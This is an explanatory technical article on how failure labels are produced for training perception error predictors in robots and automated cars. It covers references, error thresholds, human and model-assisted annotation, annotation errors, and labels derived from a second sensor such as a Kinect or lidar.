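# Where failure labels come from when training perception error predictors

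## What a failure label is and what the predictor learns from it

Robots and automated cars use a perception system, software that turns raw sensor readings into statements about their surroundings, such as "a pedestrian is 14 m ahead", "a wall is 3 m away" or "the robot is at this point on the map". The system can be an object detector, a depth estimator or a visual localiser (which works out the robot's position from camera images), and every kind makes mistakes. Many of these mistakes are not visible in the output. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian still returns a list of objects that looks complete. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) call these silent failures in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*.

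A failure predictor is a second model that takes the perception system's sensor data or internal activations as input and estimates how likely that system is to be wrong at that moment. Some authors call it an introspection model or a runtime monitor. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes an early one, trained to score images from the forward camera of a small drone during flights through dense forest. Whenever the score passed 0.5, the drone abandoned its planned path and spent three seconds changing position without turning, to get better images.

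A car can instead slow down, ask the driver to take over, brake hard, or switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect perception system. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) describe problems with most of these options. A handover is dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway, and a simple controller that needs no learned perception is hard to design for a complex vehicle. Needless alarms can therefore do harm, as missed ones can, and which alarms the predictor treats as needless depends on what counted as a failure in its training data.

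### Building the label

A perception system F takes sensor input z and produces output F(z). *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes F(z) as the true state plus an error whose distribution depends on z. A failure predictor uses that dependence. For example, a surface without texture makes a large error in stereo depth more likely, and the lack of texture is visible in z. To learn the dependence, the predictor must be trained on recorded moments for which a person or a program has already decided whether F failed. Making that decision takes four steps.

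1. Obtain a *reference* r, an estimate of the true state that ought to be better than F(z).
2. Compute the *error measure* d(F(z), r), which turns the gap between output and reference into a number.
3. Compare that number with the *error threshold* τ.
4. Record the *failure label* next to z: y = 1 if d > τ, and y = 0 otherwise.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) uses "ground truth" for a perfect, objective description of the world and "reference" for an approximation from a superior perception system. A *true failure* occurs when the error against the real state x exceeds the threshold, d(F(z), x) > τ. The label y is a judgment of whether a true failure occurred, and it can be wrong.

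In an invented example, a car's camera system reports a pedestrian at 14 m who is actually standing at 12 m. The camera sits 1.5 m above the road, and the software computes distance from the point where the pedestrian's feet touch the ground. The distance is wrong because a knock has tilted the camera by about one degree since its last calibration. Whether this error counts as a failure depends on choices made in the first three steps. Intersection over union (IoU), a common error measure in the table, is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

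| Reference | Error measure | Value of d | τ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner, 12 m | Distance error | 2 m | 1 m | Failure |
| Laser scanner, 12 m | Distance error | 2 m | 3 m | No failure |
| Laser scanner, 12 m | Error as a share of the distance | 17% | 20% | No failure |
| Hand-drawn image box, converted to 14 m | Distance error | 0 m | 1 m | No failure |
| Hand-drawn image box | 1 − IoU in the image | 0.1 | 0.5 | No failure |
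| Laser scanner, footprint at 12 m | 1 − IoU seen from above | 1 | 0.5 | Failure |

In the fourth row, the annotator places the box exactly on the pedestrian, but the conversion to metres uses the same stale calibration, so the reference contains the error it is meant to reveal. The last two rows use the same type of measure and the same threshold but give different labels, because a box can fit a person almost perfectly in the image while the two footprints on the road are two metres apart and do not overlap.

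Published labels differ just as much. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, predict the misses of a detector that uses laser-scanner data. They count an object as found if a detection of the same class lies within 3 m of it on the ground plane, so the pedestrian above would count as found. They state that their label does not separate an omitted object from a badly placed one. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, use camera images. They match each detection to the annotated box of the same class that it overlaps most, require an IoU of at least 0.5, and call the frame a failure if any annotated object is unmatched. Earlier work often labelled frames by mean average precision, a standard detection score, but Keser and Knoll avoid it because averaging over classes can hide a single missed object.

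The choice of threshold alone can determine most of the failure labels. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) monitored a system that draws lane maps from camera images, and called a frame a failure if the matched lanes were off by more than 0.5 m on average. Raising that threshold from 0.3 m to 0.75 m cut the share of failures from 80.4% to 13.8%, so two-thirds of the frames changed label although the lane maps stayed the same. Ferreira and colleagues observe that a system with a continuous output always commits some error, so calling some of it failure requires a threshold. Some engineers take the threshold τ from a perception contract, a stated bound on perception error under which a proof of safe behaviour holds, while others pick a round number.

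### From label to probability

Suppose that, among all recorded moments whose input is z, a share q carries the label y = 1. Zimmermann and colleagues train with cross-entropy, a common loss for yes/no labels. For an output g, its average value at this input is

L(g) = −q log g − (1 − q) log(1 − g).

The derivative, −q/g + (1 − q)/(1 − g), is zero only at g = q. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the predictor's output therefore approaches P(y = 1 | z), the probability that the *recorded* label is 1. This equals the probability of a true failure only if the labels are correct, or if the false failures and missed failures happen to cancel out.

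With the tilted camera, every pedestrian at 12 m appears at 14 m. The hand-drawn reference also places the pedestrian at 14 m, so each moment enters the training set with y = 0. Even a perfectly trained predictor then outputs a failure probability near zero for the car's most systematic error. A test set will not reveal the error if the same annotators labelled that set in the same way.

Many predictors do not output even P(y = 1 | z) as it stands, because failures are the minority and developers rebalance the classes. Keser and Knoll multiply the loss on failure frames by w, the number of correct frames divided by the number of failures. Repeating the derivation with that weight gives

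g/(1 − g) = w · q/(1 − q).

With a base rate (the share of all cases that are failures) of 10%, w is 9, and a frame with the average risk of 10% gets a score of 0.5. The predictor still ranks riskier frames above safer ones, but a score above an alarm limit of 0.5 no longer means "more likely wrong than right". Getting probabilities requires undoing the weighting or recalibrating on data with the natural proportion of failures.

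The label also applies only to one particular F. If engineers retrain the detector or recalibrate the camera, F(z) changes and the old labels no longer apply. Rabiee and Biswas accept that the predictor then needs retraining too, but they expect small updates to leave F's error pattern mostly unchanged, so that fine-tuning the existing predictor will be enough.

### What carries the label

So far, each label has applied to a frame, meaning one camera image or one sweep of a laser scanner. Labeling whole frames is convenient because an alarm usually concerns the whole scene, but it makes crowded frames more likely to be labeled as failures. If a detector misses each object with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, a frame with five objects has about a 10% chance of being labeled a failure, and a frame with thirty has about a 45% chance. A predictor can therefore do fairly well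 on such labels by estimating how crowded the scene is. Yatbaz and colleagues may have seen this effect when they used the detector's highest confidence score in each frame as an alarm signal, with lower confidence meaning a stronger alarm. A failed frame received a stronger alarm than a sound one only 43.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. They attribute this to failed frames tending to contain more objects and therefore having a higher top score.

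Labels on smaller units show where the error is. A label can apply to a single object, although a missed object leaves no detection for a predictor to score. It can also apply to an image patch. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) describes predictors that give the probability of error for the region of sensor data on which an output depends. When the output is a depth map or a segmentation (which assigns a class to each pixel), every pixel can have its own failure label.

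Other units are closer to the robot's actions. Daftry and colleagues labeled each candidate flight path by whether perception had correctly judged it free of collisions. A label can also cover a time window or refer to a later moment. Yatbaz and colleagues moved their labels up to 2.5 seconds into the future and found prediction only modestly worse. They concede that part of this result may come from errors that persist from frame to frame, rather than from the predictor anticipating new ones.

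A label can also be a number or a type of error instead of a yes or no. Daftry and colleagues trained on a score between 0 and 1, the share of flight paths that perception had judged correctly, and applied a cut-off only in flight. Others predict the size of the error directly. Rabiee and Biswas train the predictor to output a distribution of errors, because a planner can use the odds of a 2 m error and of a 20 m error separately, and the label y = 1 does not distinguish them. In practice, they simplify this by predicting the length of the error vector without its direction. A label may instead identify the error as a missed object, a phantom object, a wrong class or a wrong place.

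Zimmermann and colleagues defend the binary label. They argue that a predicted loss is a proxy, while a label for whether an image contains a missed person trains the predictor on the event that matters. That seems right when the event is as well defined as a missed person, but less so for a depth estimate or a lane boundary, where failure is defined only once somebody has chosen the threshold τ. Storing the error d along with the label y is an easy precaution, because it lets people apply a new threshold later, which they can't do with y alone. Advani and colleagues released the continuous errors along with the labels for their 61,432 samples.

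### Four sources and how to compare them

The reference, or the label itself, can come from four sources. In human annotation, people mark in the recordings what the perception system should have reported. A supervisory sensor can supply the reference automatically if it is present during data collection and more trusted than the robot's ordinary equipment, as the stereo camera was for Daftry and colleagues' single camera. Later frames yield a hindsight label, because a robot that has driven closer to an object can usually estimate more accurately where the object was a few seconds earlier. An outcome label is based on what the robot or its supervisor did, such as a collision, a takeover or a wrong plan, and needs no comparison with a reference.

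These sources differ first in accuracy. If the reference is always within ε of the true state and d satisfies the triangle inequality, the measured error differs from the true error by at most ε, so the label can be wrong only when the true error is within ε of τ. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, satellite positioning with ground-station correction locates a suitably equipped person to within a few centimetres. That is accurate enough to label a 2 m error correctly against a 1 m threshold. The label can still be wrong if the clocks disagree, because a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in a tenth of a second, which is more than the threshold. The error bound also doesn't apply when the pedestrian is missing from the reference.

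Coverage is the share of relevant situations for which a source provides any label. The same satellite receivers cover only road users who carry one, and the receivers work poorly near tall buildings, under trees and in tunnels. Such gaps are rarely random. For example, Advani and colleagues excluded frames in which no predicted lane was close enough to a real one to be paired with it, and some of those frames presumably contain the worst lane maps in the set.

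The effort of labeling limits how much a training set can cover. Rabiee and Biswas object to manual labels because they are cumbersome to produce and because the resulting predictor is accurate only in the kinds of places that were labeled. Every drive produces outcome labels without extra labeling work, but *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* rules out learning task failures directly from sensor data because catastrophic failures are too rare to fill a training set.

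Independence means that the reference does not make errors for the same reasons as F. The tilted camera example did not meet this condition. The 2021 review of perception testing raises the same concern about any reference that comes from the sensors under test, because such a reference cannot be used to check how those sensors are mounted on the vehicle. Shared errors are worse than random errors of equal size because they turn true failures into confident "no failure" labels in the conditions where F is weak.

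The remaining requirement is relevance to safety. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) distinguishes misperceptions from hazardous misperceptions. For example, a pedestrian may be 12 m away but perceived at 14 m. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h needs just over 12 m to stop, ignoring reaction time. A plan based on 14 m would seem to leave almost 2 m to spare, but the car would reach the pedestrian. From 30 km/h, the car stops in under 5 m, so the same error does no harm. Underestimating the distance by 2 m would also do no harm beyond causing some early braking.

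Developers can make the label somewhat more relevant by narrowing what counts as a failure. Zimmermann and colleagues consider only missed persons, and Yatbaz and colleagues consider only road users up to 50 m ahead and within 5.5 m to either side. Going further requires knowledge of the planner, the software that decides how the car moves, because the harm depends on how the car responds to the error. If developers simulate the whole car to measure which errors are dangerous, they have to measure again after even a minor update to the driving software.

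## Labels from human annotation

Human annotators supply the reference for an object detector by drawing boxes on recorded images or laser-scanner sweeps. Often these boxes already exist, because developers bought them to train the detector. But a detector makes unusually few errors on its own training images, so failure labels from those images would understate how often it fails. Keser and Knoll therefore divided the 7,481 annotated images of KITTI, a dataset recorded on German roads, into three parts. They trained the detector on 60% and kept 20% for testing, which left 20%, or about 1,500 images, for computing failure labels and training the failure predictor.

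### From boxes to a frame label

Before comparing detections with the annotated boxes, a program drops every detection whose confidence score is below a limit, and the choice of limit affects the labels. Yatbaz and colleagues keep detections that score above 0.1, so an object counts as found even when the detector reported it with low confidence. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) used a limit of 0.5 for two detectors and 0.98 for a third, which made many false detections with high confidence. If a car's planner receives only detections above 0.5, labels computed at 0.1 will record "no failure" for some objects whose detections never reached the planner.

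Next, the program pairs detections with annotated objects of the same class, one to one, and rejects any pair whose IoU is below a minimum, usually 0.5. It then labels each unpaired annotated object as a missed object and each unpaired detection as a false detection.

In crowds, the order in which a program pairs boxes with objects can change the labels. Suppose two pedestrians, A and B, stand 0.45 box widths apart, and the detector has placed both of their boxes a quarter of a width too far left. Each box overlaps its own pedestrian with an IoU of 0.60. But B's box overlaps A with an IoU of 0.67, so a greedy program that takes the best overlap first gives B's box to A. The leftover box overlaps B with an IoU of only 0.18, so the program records a missed object and a false detection. The Hungarian algorithm minimizes the total cost of the assignment and would match both pedestrians. Ramanagopal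 and colleagues use it to pair tracked boxes with detections, while Keser and Knoll match greedily.

Here is an invented frame with three annotated objects and three detections.

| Annotated object | Box size (pixels) | Detection | IoU | Result at a minimum of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100 × 60 | Right size, 5 pixels too far right | 0.90 | Found |
| Near pedestrian | 40 × 100 | Lowest 30 pixels cut off | 0.70 | Found |
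| Far pedestrian | 10 × 24 | Right size, 5 pixels too far right | 0.33 | Missed object and false detection |

The same five-pixel error is harmless for the car but prevents the far pedestrian from being matched. That one misplaced box counts as two errors, because it leaves both an object and a detection unmatched.

A predictor that scores whole frames needs one label for all three objects. Under Keser and Knoll's rule, a single missed object makes a frame a failure, so this frame is one. An older method computes mean average precision for the frame. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the program adds a class's detections from most to least confident. The car class scores 1. The pedestrian class scores 0.5 if the good detection has the higher confidence, so the mean is 0.75. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object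 Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) labels the lowest-scoring k% of frames as failures, which fixes the base rate in advance. Under this rule, a frame's label depends on how the other frames score, so a frame that scores 0.75 could pass with a poor detector and fail with a good one.

"Ignore" rules exclude some objects from the comparison. An ignored object cannot count as missed, and a detection that matches it does not count as false. Annotators mark ignore regions where drawing every box is impractical, such as around a distant crowd, and benchmarks also ignore objects below a certain size. Ramanagopal and colleagues follow KITTI in ignoring anything less than 25 pixels tall. The far pedestrian in the table is 24 pixels tall, so that rule changes the frame's label from "failure" to "no failure".

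Such rules avoid penalising a detector for objects that annotators can hardly see, but the predictor learns that missing those objects does not count as a failure. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall shrinks below 25 pixels at about 49 m. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 100 km/h needs 48 m to stop. A 25-pixel cutoff therefore excludes pedestrians at roughly the distance where the car would have to start braking for them.

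### Predictors trained on annotated data

In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) introduced an early general method called ALERT. They ran an existing vision system on annotated images, computed its accuracy on each one, and trained a regression model to predict that accuracy from 14 generic image features, such as colour and texture. For systems that assign a class to each pixel, one accuracy measure was the share of pixels classified correctly. They also applied ALERT to software that estimates vanishing points in photographs of rooms, using half of the images for training and half for testing.

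To measure the benefit, they gave the vision system one point for a correct output, minus half a point for an incorrect one, and zero when ALERT made it decline. They report that the accuracy cut-off counted 65% of images as correct, and say that declining raised the score by up to seven times. These figures are inconsistent, because answering every time with 65% correct earns 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.475 points per image, and even a perfect predictor could raise that only to 0.65. If 65% were incorrect instead, answering every time would earn 0.025 points, and a sevenfold gain would be possible, so the paper probably has the two shares swapped. Either way, the size of the gain depends heavily on how many images the cut-off counts as failures.

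Zhang and colleagues also address the objection that anyone with enough annotations to predict failures could use them to improve the vision system instead. They reply that some vision systems do not learn from data, that knowing a segmentation is wrong reveals little about the right one, and that ALERT uses whole-image features that the vision system may not use. These arguments are less convincing for a modern detector, which learns from these same boxes and whose internal activations often serve as the predictor's input. Developers of such a detector must choose whether to use the 20% of images they set aside to improve the detector or to train a predictor. The reason for using them to train a predictor is that even the improved detector will make some errors, and the robot needs warning of them.

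In *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019), Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub label image regions instead of whole frames. They noticed that traffic signs the detector misses often still cause strong activity in its internal feature maps. Their program outlines active regions where the detector reported nothing, and labels a region as a failure if its IoU with an annotated sign is at least 0.5. A classifier then learns to distinguish these failures from other active regions. On Belgian test images, it found 80% of the failure regions (recall), and about 90% of the regions it flagged were failures (precision). At the same recall, a classifier trained on the detector's rejected proposals had a precision of 49%. With simulated fog, the original classifier's precision fell to 76.5%. The recall figure excludes missed signs that caused no activity, because only active regions are labeled. The classifier was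 also trained on the detector's own training images, where misses are likely to be rarer and perhaps of a different kind than on new images.

The same group's 2020 predictor works on frames and uses pooled activations from the detector's last convolutional layer. Its main metric is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed frame gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. On KITTI, it reached 0.902 with one version of the detector and 0.846 with another. Rahman and colleagues also ranked frames by the number of confident detections, on the assumption that crowded scenes cause errors. This ranking scored 0.110 with the second version of the detector, so it was mostly backwards. Reversing it would give 0.890, higher than the trained predictor's 0.846.

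The pooling rule, which averages precision within a frame, may explain this. If the detector misses the only pedestrian in a frame, the pedestrian class scores 0, but if it misses one of ten, the class can still score 0.9. Sparse frames are therefore more likely to fail, so a predictor can use a low object count as a shortcut. When any missed object counts as a failure, the shortcut is a high object count instead. The low-count shortcut is weaker on BDD100K, a larger and more varied set of driving images, where the reversed count would score about 0.63, against about 0.8 for the trained predictor.

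In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (2023), Yatbaz and colleagues describe predicting mean average precision from raw activations as the state of the art at the time. They processed the activations before training, which cut the share of missed errors on BDD100K by 14%. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues adopted the any-missed-object rule for laser-scanner detectors and found that a detector's early layers carry more information about failures than its final layer.

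Both of the 2026 predictors use this rule. Keser and Knoll combine activations from four layers of an image detector and let the network learn how much weight to give each layer. They reached an AUROC of 0.912 on KITTI and 0.805 on BDD100K with a detector called DETR, and 0.842 and 0.716 with an older detector, Faster R-CNN. On KITTI with DETR, their predictor had a higher AUROC than a simpler one that used only the last layer, but it missed more of the failed frames at the chosen alarm limit (21% against 6%).

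In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues used far more data, with 22,507 annotated laser sweeps for training, 3,040 of them failures. Their predictor reads a short sequence of sweeps instead of one, which raised AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. If the alarm threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the failures in the test set, the predictor also raises an alarm on 75.9% of the frames without a failure. Over the 6,019 test frames, that is roughly 870 correct alarms and 3,900 false ones. *TRIM* recommends the predictor only as one signal among several.

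### How annotations go wrong

All of these scores treat the annotated boxes as the truth. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) looked for annotation errors in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*. They searched the validation set of Lyft's public driving dataset, which a leading commercial vendor had annotated, and found errors in 32 of 46 scenes. The errors included unannotated vehicles, some of them moving and within 20 m of the recording car. They also exhaustively checked one 15-second scene from their own organisation and found 24 objects that annotators had not labelled at any point while the objects were in view.

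These numbers show that missing boxes are common in some professionally annotated data, but they don't give an error rate per box. The Lyft data contained too many errors for the team to count them all, and a single scene is weak evidence about a whole dataset. Kang and colleagues found only one missing box among objects that annotators had otherwise followed correctly. This suggests that annotators tend to overlook an object in every frame or in none, so the same mistake appears many times in the data used to train a predictor.

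The objects that annotators overlook can also be hard to detect. In one case, annotators missed a motorcycle that was close to the recording car but mostly hidden behind other vehicles and visible for less than a second. The organisation's first internal audit missed it too. A detector could easily miss it for the same reasons.

Loose boxes are another kind of annotation error, and they affect the labels of small objects most. For example, if a pedestrian occupies 11 × 26 pixels, the annotator's box may be 2 pixels too loose on every side and the detector's box 1 pixel too tight. The detector's box then has an IoU of 0.76 with the actual pedestrian but only 0.48 with the annotated box, so the pedestrian counts as missed. Matching by the distance between box centres, as in *TRIM*, avoids this problem because an even margin does not move the centre.

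In other cases there is no single right box. If a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, one annotator may draw only the visible part and another the whole body. Annotators may also disagree about whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Merging classes removes some of these disputes. Keser and Knoll put pedestrians, cyclists and riders into one class called "People". The remaining disagreement need not mislead the predictor. If half the annotators would draw a box that makes the detection count as a failure, and frames are assigned to annotators at random, the predictor's output for such cases approaches 0.5, which reflects the split among annotators. But if one team annotates all the night recordings, the predictor may learn that team's habits as if they were effects of darkness.

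The effect of an annotation error on the failure label depends on which detector errors the labelling rule counts. The table applies when everything else in the frame is correct.

| Annotation error | Detector's behaviour | Only missed objects count | False detections count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object left out | Finds it | Correct label | False failure |
| Object left out | Misses it | Missed failure | Missed failure |
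| Box too loose | Draws an acceptable box, but IoU falls below 0.5 | False failure | False failure |
| Box around nothing | Reports nothing | False failure | False failure |

The first row is relevant to two of Keser and Knoll's examples, in which their predictor raised alarms on a frame with distant vehicles and on one with a bicycle. The detector had found these objects, but the annotators had not boxed them. Keser and Knoll attribute the false alarms to the missing annotations. But their rule counts only missed objects, so even with the missing boxes added, both frames would be labelled "no failure" and the alarms would still be false. Missing annotations could explain the alarms only if the detector also missed some other object that nobody had annotated.

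When false detections count too, missing boxes become a larger problem as detectors improve. Suppose that a detector misses 1% of 10,000 objects and annotators independently leave out another 1%. The detector fails on 100 objects, and one of those is probably absent from the annotations as well, so the program records 99 true failures. It also records 99 false ones, where the detector correctly reported an object that the annotators had left out. Half of the recorded failures are then the annotators' errors. If e is the detector's error rate and a is the annotators', the annotators' share of recorded failures is

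a(1 − e) / [a(1 − e) + e(1 − a)].

If annotators miss 1% of objects, the share of failure labels caused by their mistakes is 8% for a detector that misses 10% of objects, 50% for one that misses 1%, and 91% for one that misses 0.1%. In the last case, a failure predictor would mostly learn which objects annotators overlook.

Labels go wrong in another way if annotators and the detector tend to miss the same objects. Suppose the detector also missed 50 of the 100 objects that the annotators omitted. The program then records 50 true failures and 50 false ones, so annotator errors still account for half of the recorded failures. But 50 true failures are now missing from the training data, and these are likely to include the hidden and briefly visible objects that a failure predictor would be most useful for. Developers can estimate this overlap by labeling a small random set, called an audit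 sample, with great care.

Annotators also have to label more data to find each true failure as detectors improve. If a detector misses one object in a thousand, annotators must draw about a million boxes to supply a thousand missed objects. Ramanagopal and colleagues argue that hand labelling cannot keep up with deployed fleets, which may have hundreds of cars, each with several cameras taking tens of images per second.

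### Annotation with help from models

Letting a model draw the boxes first can reduce this work. Annotators then accept, move or delete its suggestions and add whatever is missing. They save the most time on ordinary, clearly visible objects, where they can accept a box with a click instead of drawing it. Bogdoll, Sartoris and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation*, warn that reference labels in large vision datasets are often error-prone when large models produce them automatically. Human review removes some of those errors, but annotators are more likely to overlook a missing box than a wrong one, because nothing on the screen draws their attention to the missed object.

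This becomes serious when the model suggesting labels resembles the detector under study. In the extreme case, they are the same model. If it misses 100 of 10,000 objects and annotators add 70 of these, the reference still lacks 30 objects, and all 30 are detector failures labelled as correct. If annotators instead worked from a blank image and left out 30 objects at random, they would hide an average of 0.3 detector failures. An ordinary quality check would measure the same 0.3% omission rate in both cases.

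Accepted suggestions can hide other errors as well. If the model draws a box around a person on a poster and the annotator keeps it, a detector that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. If the annotator accepts a slightly misplaced box, a detector with the same bias appears perfectly accurate.

Using a different model for the suggestions helps to the extent that its errors differ from the detector's. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, may name rare objects that were missing from the driving detector's training data, so its mistakes could overlap less with the detector's. However, small, distant and half-hidden objects are hard for any model given only the same image. Developers can check how much the suggestions influence annotators by hiding them on a random share of frames and comparing the results.

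It is safer to use the model after the annotators have finished. Kang and colleagues ran a detector over scenes that had already been annotated, collected the objects it detected that no annotator had boxed, and ranked them by how plausible their size and speed were over time. In the Lyft scenes, 69% of the top ten candidates were objects the annotators had missed, compared with at most 39% for simpler hand-written rules. In the exhaustively checked scene, the method found 18 of the 24 missing objects. The method worked better on their own organisation's data than on Lyft's, which they attribute mainly to having trained the detector for their own data on audited annotations.

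People can also judge outputs instead of drawing boxes. Bogdoll and colleagues trained two models in different ways to decide which points in a laser sweep belong to moving objects. The models agreed on about 95% of the points. Where they disagreed, a person checked the camera images and neighbouring frames to see which model was wrong. Reviewing only the disagreements would save a great deal of work, but it would miss errors that both models make. The researchers inspected over 20,000 frames and found rare cases of such errors, including one in which both models classified two walking pedestrians as stationary. Kang and colleagues' search has the same gap, because an object that both the annotators and the detector missed never enters the list of candidates.

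## Labels from disagreement with a second sensor

At night, a pedestrian in dark clothes can be almost invisible to both annotators and detectors in a camera image, but still reflect enough laser light to stand out in a lidar (laser scanner) scan. A program can use the lidar as the supervisory sensor and label the camera system's errors without an annotator. Once trained, the failure predictor can run on robots that have only cameras.

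Engineers trained one sensor's software on another sensor's output well before anyone used the idea to predict failures. Van Hecke, de Croon and colleagues (2016) describe the best-known case in *Persistent self-supervised learning principle*. The driverless racing car Stanley had a short-range laser scanner, and its software used the scanner's data on nearby ground to learn which colours in the camera image meant road. It then found road farther ahead by colour alone. Van Hecke's own drone learned to judge distance from a single image, with its stereo camera as the reference. The stereo depth maps contained large errors, so the team averaged each map to one number before training on it. Averaging reduces random errors but not those that shift every pixel in the same direction, and it can't be used to train a failure predictor that has to locate errors within the image.

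### A depth camera as the reference

Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, used a second sensor to label the failures of a stereo obstacle detector on a small wheeled robot. This supervisory sensor was a Kinect, a depth camera that measures distance with infrared light. A person drove the robot by joystick while both sensors recorded 30 frames a second. Afterwards a program paired the frames by time and processed each pair as follows.

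1. Lay a grid of points over the ground in front of the robot.
2. For each point, run the stereo detector to find out whether the ground within 10 cm is free of obstacles.
3. Answer the same question from the Kinect's depth image.
4. Compute where the point appears in the left camera image and cut out a patch of 100 × 100 pixels there.
5. Store the patch with a label from this table.

| Kinect | Stereo detector | Label |
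|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | True negative |
| Free | Obstacle | False positive |
| Obstacle | Free | False negative |
| Obstacle | Obstacle | True positive |

False positives and false negatives are both failures, but a false negative can lead to a collision, while a false positive usually causes only a detour. The procedure uses the 10 cm radius instead of an error threshold in metres, so the size of error that counts as a failure varies. If a chair leg stands 9 cm from a grid point and stereo places it at 11 cm, the program records a false negative for an error of 2 cm, but an error of 10 cm in the middle of a wide box does not change the label.

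The robot drove more than 1.4 km, inside several buildings and outdoors on asphalt, concrete and tile, both wet and dry. This produced about 120,000 frames and 6 million labelled patches, far more than anyone would label by hand. Successive frames are on average only 1.2 cm apart, though, so most patches are near copies of others and the data is less varied than its size suggests. Rabiee and Biswas kept each drive whole when they split the data, so near copies from the same drive could not end up in both the training and test sets.

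A convolutional network then learned to predict the four labels from the patch alone. Rabiee and Biswas ran it 20 times on each patch with random units switched off, and used the spread of the answers to measure its uncertainty. Discarding the 30% of patches with the largest spread raised the accuracy, averaged over the four classes, by about six points to above 96%. They also trained a predictor for a different stereo method, which reconstructs depth at every pixel. Both stereo methods mistook a reflection in floor tiles for a hole, but only the original one missed a wall without texture. In the example they show, the predictions matched this difference.

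All these scores treat the Kinect as correct. Sunlight interferes with its infrared camera, so the team could collect outdoor labels only when there was little sun. The training set therefore has no bright, low sun, which is hard for cameras. When they grouped the predicted failures by appearance, the two main causes were reflections and glare, and dark strips at the foot of walls. Those surfaces are also hard for a Kinect to measure, because a shiny floor can reflect its infrared light away from the sensor and a dark strip can absorb it. Some of the recorded stereo failures may therefore be Kinect failures. Rabiee and Biswas don't report a hand check that would settle this, and their published procedure has no label for a point where the Kinect gets no reading.

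### From disagreement to a distribution of errors

In 2023 Rabiee and Biswas generalised the method from yes/no verdicts to any output that a program can subtract from a reference. They treat the difference between the two estimates as one sample from the perception system's error distribution. With x for the true state, F(z) for the perception output and r for the reference, the difference is

F(z) − r = (F(z) − x) − (r − x).

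This is the error of the perception system minus the error of the reference. Rabiee and Biswas assume that r is close enough to x for the last bracket to vanish. If it doesn't vanish, the variance of the difference is

σ_F² + σ_r² − 2c σ_F σ_r,

where σ_F and σ_r are the standard deviations of the two errors and c is their correlation. Suppose that a stereo camera's depth error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. With an independent lidar accurate to 0.05 m, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.502 m, which is as good as exact. With an independent reference no better than the stereo camera, they spread by 0.71 m, and the predictor learns to be too pessimistic. With a reference that is equally poor and whose errors correlate with the camera's at 0.8, they spread by only 0.32 m, and the predictor learns to be too optimistic. A constant error common to both sensors disappears entirely.

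For depth estimation, the program converts every pixel of the supervisory depth image into a point in space, projects that point into the primary camera's image, and subtracts the point's depth from the depth estimated there. The predictor outputs an error distribution with three flat pieces: depth too small by more than a threshold, depth about right, and depth too large by more than the threshold. An estimate that is too large counts as a false negative because the obstacle is closer than estimated. Flat pieces are easier to learn than a full curve, but they lose much of the benefit of predicting a distribution, because an error just over the threshold gets the same density as one near the sensor's maximum range. The real robot's data again came from a 1.4 km collection with a Kinect, and Rabiee and Biswas describe the accuracy there as "reasonably high" both indoors and outdoors.

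They also applied the method to GA-Net, a neural network that estimates stereo depth. They tested it in a driving simulator, which supplies perfect depth for every pixel, and counted a pixel as a failure if the estimate was off by more than 1 m. The paper reports a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.87 for the failure predictor. These figures appear to be averages over failed and correct pixels, because a method that flagged almost nothing got a recall of exactly 0.50. If so, they imply that about 2.5% of pixels were failures, that the predictor flagged about 80% of those failures, and that only about 27% of the flagged pixels were failures.

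A common alternative is to train several copies of the perception network and treat the spread of their outputs as uncertainty. By the same calculation, three copies of GA-Net caught about 74% of the failed pixels, and a third of their flags were right. In a simulated neighbourhood that neither GA-Net nor the predictor had seen in training, the predictor caught 74% of the failed pixels and 25% of its flags were right, while the three copies caught 72% and 36% of their flags were right. The predictor was faster and used less memory, needing 17 milliseconds and 17 MB per image, compared with 245 milliseconds and 222 MB for the three copies. The experiment is weak evidence about second sensors because a simulator's depth has none of the faults of a real reference.

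### Lidar and radar as references for cameras

A Kinect suits a slow indoor robot. Rabiee and Biswas recommend lidar for cars and for robots that work in daylight. They suggest fitting it to a few vehicles in a fleet and sharing the trained predictor with the rest. To check an object detector against lidar, a program has to convert the point cloud into something comparable with a bounding box in an image.

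1. Rotate and shift each lidar point p into the camera's coordinates, q = Rp + t, using the measured calibration (R, t) between the two sensors.
2. Project it into the image. A point X metres to the right, Y metres down and Z metres ahead lands fX/Z pixels right of the image centre and fY/Z below it, where f is the focal length in pixels.
3. Remove the points on the road surface and group the remainder into clusters of neighbouring points.
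4. Match clusters to detections by overlap in the image, and compare their distances.
5. Record an unmatched cluster as a missed object, an unmatched detection as a false detection, and a matched pair with very different distances as a range error.

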